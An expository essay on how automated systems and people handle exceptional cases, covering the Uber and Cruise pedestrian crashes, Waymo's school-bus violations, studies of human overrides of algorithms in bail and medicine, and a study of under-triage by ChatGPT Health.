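*Novelty detection* is meant to measure how unfamiliar a case is, separately from the system's confidence in its answer. One method compares the features that a network extracts from a scene with those of its training examples, which is more useful than comparing pixels. Another trains several networks from different starting points and checks whether their outputs differ, since training does less to make the outputs match on cases the data didn't cover.

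A car that stops whenever it detects a novel scene could stop mostly for false alarms. Suppose its detector catches 95% of novel scenes and wrongly flags only 1% of familiar ones. If one scene in 10,000 is novel, a million scenes produce 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The car would stop for about 105 false alarms for each novel scene it caught, and many of those novel scenes would be harmless.

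Exceptions are even harder, because every part of the scene may be familiar, as with the construction worker's stop sign. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Cones, barriers and freeway lanes are all common, so a detector that looks for strange objects may find none.

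### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, obtained the car's data. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her and predicted her path as follows.

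| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and not moving, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
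| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement, but it discarded the record of her earlier positions every time it changed her label. When it relabeled her as a "bicycle" or "vehicle", it therefore had no record of her moving sideways and assumed she would travel along the lane, as bicycles and vehicles usually do. It treated unknown objects as stationary.

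The sensors gave the car enough time to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. When the label first became "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 48 metres away (calculated from the distance the NTSB gives for an earlier moment), so a correct prediction even then would have left just enough room.

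By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid her within those limits. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because its design allowed maximum braking only if that would prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

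There were at least two faults. First, the software failed to recognize an unusual case. It had no suitable model of a person crossing mid-block, and it discarded the evidence that would have shown the model it used was wrong. The repeated changes of label were also a warning, since a careful driver who can't tell whether the thing ahead is a car, a bicycle or something else slows down until it's clear. Second, Uber's design gave a great deal of weight to avoiding needless braking and very little to reducing the speed at which the car might hit someone. The software's estimate of the pedestrian's path was also wrong, but mostly because of the first fault.

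Rarity explains little of this. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people do cross roads between crosswalks. Investigators counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road near the crash, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

Uber relied on a human operator to deal with emergencies, and the operator was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road, assuming perfect sensors. Its simpler system avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other 3.

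After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake fully even when it can't prevent a collision. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That is Uber's own claim, but the changes fit the diagnosis. Neither required new examples of people with bicycles, since one kept a record the car already had and the other changed when the car was allowed to brake.

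### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the causes in a redacted 86-page report, which Koopman (2024) used to study the crash. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong, according to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's findings. It therefore treated the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024) and applied its rule for side impacts, which was to get out of the traffic.

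That rule is usually sound, because a car left standing in a lane after a minor bump may cause another crash. A person under the car is an obvious exception that driving instructors wouldn't think to mention. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. NHTSA's summary of the case quotes the company's account of the defect, that the car might pull over instead of staying still after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

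The evidence shows that the car failed to notice the exception because its estimates were wrong. Better perception would have helped, but the design also relied too much on accurate perception. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, then by the formula above, the car should pull over only if it is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is underneath. A car that has just hit a person and lost track of her can't be that sure, so after any contact with a pedestrian, it should stay still by default until somebody has looked.

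Cruise estimated that without a repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. One person would need many lifetimes to drive that far. But Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week by autumn 2025, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* (2025). At that mileage, a fleet with Cruise's defect would be expected to have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

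Regulators also had difficulty finding out what had happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's conduct for the company and General Motors, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met government officials the next day (Cruise, 2024). In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it. A poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly in three of those meetings. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks later.

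### When stopping is the hazard

Uber's and Cruise's cars would both have done better by braking early or staying put, and so would the Waymo car that drove into the flood in San Antonio. But stopping when in doubt can also be dangerous, even apart from the risk of being hit from behind.

In December 2025, a power cut hit much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars blocked the streets, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports. Waymo had to suspend its service. On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, forcing it to take another route. According to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news article, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars obstructing emergency vehicles nearby within about 20 minutes. Many cars may stop at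 once when identical software meets the same problem all over a city, whereas one confused human driver blocks only one street.

Asking a remote assistant for help suits a car that can wait safely, but the car's software still has to recognise whether it can. Koopman points out that a power cut or an earthquake could send a surge of requests to a limited number of assistants. Even on a quiet day, an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the situation, and may have to look at earlier footage to learn whether, for example, a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit. The assistant may then lack the authority to move the car.

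Waymo's software includes features to stop its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused trouble around school buses, although they seem a sensible precaution given the ambulance in Austin.

### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, paused at such a bus, then turned and drove round its front and along its side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, and Austin's school district began to report more cases.

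Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop, but while a car was waiting, its software could calculate that it was obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle and move the car to clear the path. The features that avoid obstruction had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

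The cars had therefore noticed the buses. The error began when the software wrongly estimated that the car was blocking someone, but this could do harm only because the software also ranked the two rules wrongly. "Don't block a bus" is a good rule with an exception for a school bus that is loading children, and the software let the rule override the exception. In the terms used for San Antonio, this is mainly a fault of weighing. It is also hard to blame on the rarity of the situation, since Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week.

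Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all the affected cars so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus, but the violations continued. The Austin district had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the total had reached at least two dozen by late January, with at least four occurring after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports another nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

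At least one of the later cases had a quite different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a waiting car that there was no school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus while the car waited, and a fifth followed the car after it moved off. Until it received the wrong answer, the software had done what selective prediction is supposed to achieve. It had recognised a case that might be special, kept the car stopped and referred the right question to a person. Treating the possible school bus as a real one would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute.

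On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and noted that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction was complete. The correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo corrected it, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the six months after, most would have come after the correction even though it had halved the rate. The Austin figures suggest a fall, with about 20 violations in roughly three months of school before the update and at least four in the two months after it, which included the winter holiday.

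Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which puts the number of vehicles under inquiry at 2,895. This is a good sign because the period includes the start of a new school year, although it also includes a long summer break. But someone has to record and report a violation before a citation is issued, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a record of how the cars behaved at every stopped bus. The correction seems to have dealt with one cause and left others, which NHTSA is still trying to identify.

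### What a better average excuses

Waymo usually responds to such incidents by saying that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. It claims a fivefold reduction in crashes that cause injury and a twelvefold reduction in those that injure pedestrians. Peer-reviewed work supports this. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

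The researchers worked for Waymo, and the comparison depends on estimates of how many crashes human drivers have and don't report. But modest errors in those estimates couldn't explain a 92% reduction. The main gap in the evidence is on deaths, which are so rare per mile that even a fleet of this size can't yet support a firm comparison.

If self-driving cars kill fewer people on average than human drivers do, that is a reason not to delay them. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, compares allowing the cars on the road once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of its scenarios, waiting led to many more deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that on a certain set of trips human drivers would kill 100 people a year and robotaxis 50, including 5 in strange accidents that a careful driver would have avoided.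 Keeping the robotaxis off the road for two years to eliminate those accidents would mean 100 additional deaths. The improved cars would then prevent 5 deaths a year, so it would take 20 years to make up for the delay. The case for waiting is weaker still because a company can usually fix faults while its cars are in service.

This is a good argument against banning a fleet because of a few bizarre failures. People who dismiss it tend to forget the victims of ordinary crashes, who rarely make national news. Waymo says that in Austin alone, human drivers illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year before the school district reduced the number.

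But a company can usually repair or restrict a faulty fleet without shutting it down. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon hours when children were using the buses, and Waymo refused. Pausing for those few hours a day would have lost only a small part of whatever safety benefit the cars bring. Uber could have let its car brake hard when it couldn't avoid a crash. Even if a good average safety record justifies running the cars, it has no bearing on whether to leave a known fault in them when a repair or restriction would have little downside.

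The comparison also depends on which human driver is used. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. If so, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver, because energy rises with the square of speed.

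The quick braking deserves credit. However, the human driver in the model is in "this same situation", which seems to mean already driving at 17 mph when the child appears. Blad reports that other children and a crossing guard were in the area. A driver taking special care might have seen the guard and the double-parked SUV and slowed to 10 mph beforehand. Many human drivers wouldn't have, and some would have been speeding. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at such times, which is a better question than how fast they brake.

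The lack of collisions in the school bus incidents is also weak evidence that the cars were safe. Koopman answers companies that point to a lack of injuries by saying that "getting lucky doesn't scale". Waymo stresses in its recall report that nobody was hit and that the cars could still detect and avoid people as they drove past. That ability makes a passing Waymo car less dangerous than a distracted driver, but a law that makes everyone stop also protects children who run out too late for anyone to avoid.

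An average can also hide an increase in risk for one group. Suppose that wheelchair users suffer 1% of the pedestrian injuries that human drivers cause. If self-driving cars cut injuries to everyone else by 95% but injure 3.4 times as many wheelchair users, total pedestrian injuries still fall by about 92%. There is no evidence that this is happening, but a total for all pedestrians wouldn't reveal it if it were. A fleet can also drive tens of millions of miles without encountering many people who push themselves backwards in wheelchairs.

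## Whether people handle exceptions better

Hospitals, courts and robotaxi companies often keep a person in charge of an automated system, partly in the hope that the person will catch the cases it gets wrong. This works only if people notice exceptional facts and correctly judge what those facts imply often enough to outweigh the errors they add. People can notice things a program can't, but the errors they add are easy to overlook.

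### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book comparing expert judgement with simple formulas. People who argue for letting a person overrule a formula usually cite his example of a man whose broken leg keeps him from the cinema. The formula that predicts whether he will go doesn't account for broken legs, because hardly anybody in its data had one.

Meehl's broken leg is an unusually easy case. A broken leg is hard to mistake, and everyone knows without any data that it will probably keep a man at home. People usually overrule a formula because of much weaker evidence, such as that the man looked tired this morning. The usual reply to Meehl's example is therefore that people see exceptions where there are none.

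Suppose the formula is right in 900 of 1,000 predictions, and 20 of its 100 errors involve something as clear as a broken leg. A person who overrides it only in those 20 cases raises the total to 920. But if she also overrides it in 60 other cases on a hunch, and the formula was right in 51 of them, she corrects 9 errors and adds 51. The total falls to 878, which is worse than the formula's 900 even though she caught every broken leg.

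For a yes-or-no prediction, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Overrides that are right much less often can still be worth making when a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as with suspected cancer, where NICE's threshold for referral is a 3% risk.

### Experts against formulas

Researchers have compared experts with formulas for decades, and the formulas usually do at least as well. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies had favoured the expert, though some of the rest may have been ties. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous set of comparisons.

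These results are averages, so they are weak evidence about exceptions. If one case in 100 is an exception, a formula that gets all the exceptions wrong but 80% of the other cases right will score 79.2% overall. An expert who gets every exception right but only 78% of the other cases will score lower, at 78.2%. Most of this research also compared the person's judgments with the formula's, whereas a doctor or judge today more often sees the system's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Studies of overrides test that arrangement directly.

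### Bail judges

In the most careful such study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

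Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so it's hard to tell whether a judge was wrong to detain him. The researchers dealt with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, and the misconduct rate among those people is close to what the algorithm would produce by releasing the whole group. The researchers estimated this rate for many possible cut-offs by extrapolating from differences between judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that releasing the wrong people would count against a judge but leniency alone would not.

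Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These judges had little chance to notice a broken leg themselves, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. But the report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, including warnings from the court's pretrial officers that, for example, a defendant might threaten a witness. These warnings were good predictors of misconduct, and the weaker judges gave them too little weight while giving too much to things like an out-of-state address.

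The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

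It would be hard to let only the good judges override the algorithm. Good judges and the others overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike on paper, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which judges were good. Public scrutiny doesn't seem to help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain more often just before they faced re-election, but misconduct hardly changed.

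### Nurses and doctors

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that doctors reject between 46% and 96% of computer warnings about medication, depending on the study. The paper, whose lead author works for a company, argues that each rejection reflects an expert's knowledge about a particular patient, which software could learn from. Some rejections surely do, but doctors would also reject most warnings if most were false alarms, or if they were busy and had stopped reading them. If doctors' overrides were as poor as the typical bail judge's, a system that learned from them would mostly learn noise.

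The best evidence for overrides comes from emergency departments. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 patients whom a computer sorted by urgency on a five-level Canadian scale. Nurses changed the level for 8.5% of them, usually to a more urgent one. In the two most urgent levels, serious outcomes were at least as common under the nurses' ratings as under the computer's. In the two least urgent levels, admissions, intensive-care consultations and deaths were less common under the nurses' ratings.

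This pattern suggests that the nurses were skilled at spotting sicker patients. If they had moved patients up at random, they would have added less ill people to the urgent levels, and serious outcomes there would have become rarer. An urgent rating may itself make admission more likely, which would make the nurses' judgment look somewhat better than it was. But that effect doesn't as easily explain why there were fewer deaths among patients left in the low levels, which suggests the nurses had moved up some of the sicker ones.

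Nurses at six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system predicted hospital admissions less accurately than a model did, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the model, which was trained on 1.8 million earlier visits. Combining their predictions with the model's brought no improvement. The model included software for reading clinical text, so it may already have had much of the information the nurses noticed. Admission is also fairly common, and the study doesn't show who was better at spotting unusual cases.

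When doctors judge from the same picture as the software, their overrides look poor. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors made 1,300 assessments of ear images and then saw an AI diagnosis, which differed from their own in 499 cases. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's answer, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it.

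| Doctors | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 | 42% |
| Senior residents | 30 | 47% |
| Junior residents | 48 | 17% |

Even the professors were wrong more often than right when they kept disagreeing with the AI. But participants in this study couldn't examine the patient or ask questions, so they had little chance of finding a fact that the AI lacked.

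Experience may protect doctors against bad advice even when it doesn't improve their overrides in general. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in which family doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images with various kinds of AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which seems to concern the same study, reports that fluent explanations of wrong advice cut lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while the doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the AI more often than experienced doctors.

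The doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did much worse. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as not very sensitive. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors generally kept trusting the labels, even though they learned each patient's outcome immediately. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice.

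A doctor's own choices can make such a label look right. If she treats 24 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and only 15 of the others, she will see about 18 recoveries in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second, and the label will seem accurate unless she compares only the treated patients in each group. The asthma records were misleading for a similar reason, because past treatment had shaped the outcomes. Doctors judging skin lesions could check the AI's answer against their years of looking at lesions, but here the participants had only the label and a run of outcomes. The situation was artificial, and the participants were online volunteers who said they were doctors, but a real doctor using an unfamiliar risk score may not be much better able to check it.

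### Learning the odds from experience

The belief that people take rare dangers seriously is based partly on studies in which researchers told them the odds, but in real life people often have to learn the odds from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between gambles for small sums of money. Half of them read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which showed one random outcome per press. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real.

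| Gamble and alternative | Chose the gamble, told the odds | Chose the gamble, learned by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

The choice in the last row is the most like a safety decision. Most of the students who read the odds accepted a small, certain loss to avoid a rare large one, while most of those who learned from experience took the risk. In general, people who read the odds acted as if rare events were more likely than they really were, and people who learned from experience acted as if rare events were less likely.

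Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. The chance of missing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9^7, or 48%. Across the experiment's six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. When a rare bad outcome had turned up less often than expected, 92% chose the option that carried it, compared with 50% when it had turned up at least as often as expected.

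Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They confirmed the gap, though its size depended on the kind of choice. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly. People therefore also seem to treat experienced and described probabilities differently, at least when choosing between a gamble and a sure thing.

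The 2004 experiment counted outcomes as rare if their probability was 20% or less, but most dangers in hospitals or on roads are far rarer, which makes the sampling problem much worse. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who vaccinates 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never seeing a seizure caused by the vaccine, while a parent who has just read the figure may worry about it a great deal. The doctor's relaxed attitude is probably the better guide here, since the vaccine prevents serious diseases. But a driver who has often passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone learns to relax in the same way, and so might someone supervising a self-driving car that almost never makes a mistake.

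People, then, do not seem to give rare events their due weight naturally. Someone who learns only from experience is like a system trained on very little data. Much of the special care people take probably comes from what others tell them, through school bus laws, medical guidelines and stories of other people's disasters. Stories can also make people too cautious, as with the judges who detained harmless defendants after someone else committed a violent crime.

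### A right to be an exception

Even if people override rules badly on average, someone facing a prison sentence may feel entitled to more than a rule that works well on average. This is a moral claim that doesn't depend on whether human judgement is more accurate. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that nobody should presume a rule fits a particular person just because it is accurate overall.

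They say that anyone who wants to apply such a rule must assess how much harm the decision could do to the person, and show that the rule takes enough account of that person's circumstances and that the decision allows for the remaining uncertainty. The greater the harm, the more confident the decision-maker must be that the person is not an exception. A quick look is enough for a trivial decision, but the burden of proof falls on the decision-maker for a grave one. At present, people usually have to show that a generally accurate system was wrong for them.

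A person can't escape a decision merely by claiming to be an exception, and a mistake doesn't by itself violate the right. A correct result also doesn't prove that the decision-maker respected the right. For example, a court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes reach the correct sentence, but it still shouldn't decide that way.

Collecting more facts about each person doesn't settle the matter either. Some things can't be known in advance, and no amount of information about a newborn could justify locking it up for a murder it might commit. More facts also leave fewer similar people to learn from. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce about a million combinations, so a million past records would contain, on average, about one person who matches the one being judged.

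Cen and Raghavan think software makes the problem more urgent because it repeats its mistakes. If one employer misjudges an applicant, another may not, but if they all use the same program, they may all reject that person.

But individual treatment can be less consistent and less fair. Two defendants with the same history may get different decisions because they came before different judges. Cen and Raghavan acknowledge that the United States adopted many mandatory minimum sentences partly for this reason. In the bail study, the judges who did worse with their discretion also said they gave more weight to race, so individual consideration from them may leave a defendant worse off.

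However, strict rules still leave room for discretion. Mandatory sentences moved much of it to prosecutors, who could choose what to charge. Some juries also refused to convict murderers when conviction meant an automatic death sentence. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled out mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

The right also doesn't require a human decision. A program could satisfy it by collecting missing facts and withholding a decision when uncertainty is too high, whereas an official who approved every recommendation without looking would violate it. The right is therefore more defensible than a general right to have a person overrule the machine. It works best where delaying a decision or gathering more facts does little damage. It gives less guidance on bail, where detention harms the defendant and release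 may harm somebody else. Cen and Raghavan let a decision-maker cite disproportionate harm to others, but they leave measuring harm to other work, and hard cases depend on that measurement.

### Which exceptions people catch

People seem most reliable when they have information that the system lacks and already know what it means. A family doctor who hears that a feverish patient is having chemotherapy knows from her training what to do, even if she has never seen such a patient die. The triage nurses probably benefited from seeing the patients, while the computer had only a few entries about each one. None of these studies separates clear broken-leg cases from weaker hunches, so this conclusion is partly an inference from where overrides succeeded and failed.

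People are much less reliable when they have only the same information as the system and disagree with it, as with the ear images. They are also poor at spotting exceptions that show up only as a pattern across many cases, such as a drug that works equally well in two groups with different labels. Even experienced people do not reliably fear a danger they have never met and have been told little about.

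It may therefore help to ask people for facts more than for verdicts. If a nurse records that a patient is having chemotherapy, a doctor can check it, and engineers can add it to the system's inputs. When she records only that she disagrees with the system, nobody can tell whether she knows a relevant fact it lacks or just has a hunch. The pretrial officers in the bail study worked under somewhat similar limits, since they could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They still did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

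## The dispute over how chatbots judge medical emergencies

Someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot has no nurse to notice what the message leaves out, and may act on the answer. The most dangerous error is *under-triage*, advising a patient to seek care less urgently than their condition requires. Early in 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's health chatbot made this error in about half of its answers to emergencies. Another team then gave the same emergencies to six other models and found under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending largely on the answer format the models had to use.

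### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and his colleagues began testing it two days later, and *Nature Medicine* published their results that February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 *vignettes* (short hypothetical patient cases). One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests.

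The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. With two options for each, every vignette had 16 variants, which produced 960 answers in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

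Three doctors set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The paper calls the second half "edge cases", meaning borderline rather than rare.

Among the vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right in about 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. In non-urgent cases, it recommended too much care 95% of the time when it had only symptoms and history, but 34% when it also had measurements. In emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52%).

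Those 64 answers came from only four vignettes, each in 16 variants. Each vignette described either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One of the paper's reviewers objected to the small number of emergencies and pointed out that 960 answers are a weaker test than they sound if most of the variations make no difference.

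In response, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. OpenAI might have updated the model in the two and a half weeks between the tests, but the result makes it hard to claim that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

ChatGPT Health's wrong answers often included the relevant facts. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a DKA case, it correctly named "early or mild DKA" but treated it as something to correct at home. Nobody can be sure that these explanations reflect how the chatbot reached its answers, but if they do, it detected the danger and gave it too little weight.

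### Is the training data to blame?

The paper's explanation came from an anonymous reviewer, according to the published peer-review file. The reviewer suggested that results were poor at both ends of the scale probably because the training data would contain fewer very mild and very serious cases than ordinary ones. Ramaswamy and his colleagues agreed and added the idea to the paper as a possibility.

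This is a conjecture, since neither the reviewer nor the researchers examined the training data or trained a model on different data. Missing information could produce the same pattern, just as it moves weather forecasts toward the mean. Missing information explains the non-urgent cases better, because adding measurements to the message removed most of the errors without any change to the training data. But measurements didn't help in emergencies, where misses were more common with them (56%) than without them (47%), though that difference could be due to chance.

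The textbook emergencies also count against the simplest version of the conjecture, because a stroke is as extreme as the asthma attack and ChatGPT Health recognised it every time. Written descriptions of classic strokes are plentiful, so a more plausible but still untested idea is that the training data contains many emergencies but few that look mild at first.

### Relatives and crisis messages

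The paper also reports that ChatGPT Health's answers changed more often when family or friends played the symptoms down. In borderline cases, the share of answers that differed from the chatbot's answer to the unaltered vignette rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper gives an odds ratio of 11.7 (margin of error 3.7 to 36.6). The two percentages alone give about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

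The effect of the relatives' remarks was probably not very dangerous, despite the odds ratio of 11.7. Of the 40 answers that changed, 21 became less urgent and 19 became more urgent, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the chatbot simply believed the relatives. Nearly all the changes were between two levels that the doctors accepted, since only 3 of the 480 answers to borderline cases fell below the lowest safe level. In cases with one correct answer, the remarks had no significant effect.

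The results on suicidal thoughts are more worrying. ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner below an answer, with a link to the US crisis line, 988. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal test results, which have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal. At a reviewer's request, the researchers added five more scenarios, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four of them, and in none of the 160 answers to the other ten.

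Ramaswamy and his colleagues describe the pattern as upside down, because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Seven scenarios are too few to establish that pattern, and the researchers found no systematic link with severity, but a few cases are enough to show that a safeguard is erratic. However, the banner is a separate part of the product, so an answer may still have mentioned help when the banner was missing.

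### The same emergencies in four formats

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and few people would consult it the way the researchers did. They instructed the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, give a confidence score, and choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

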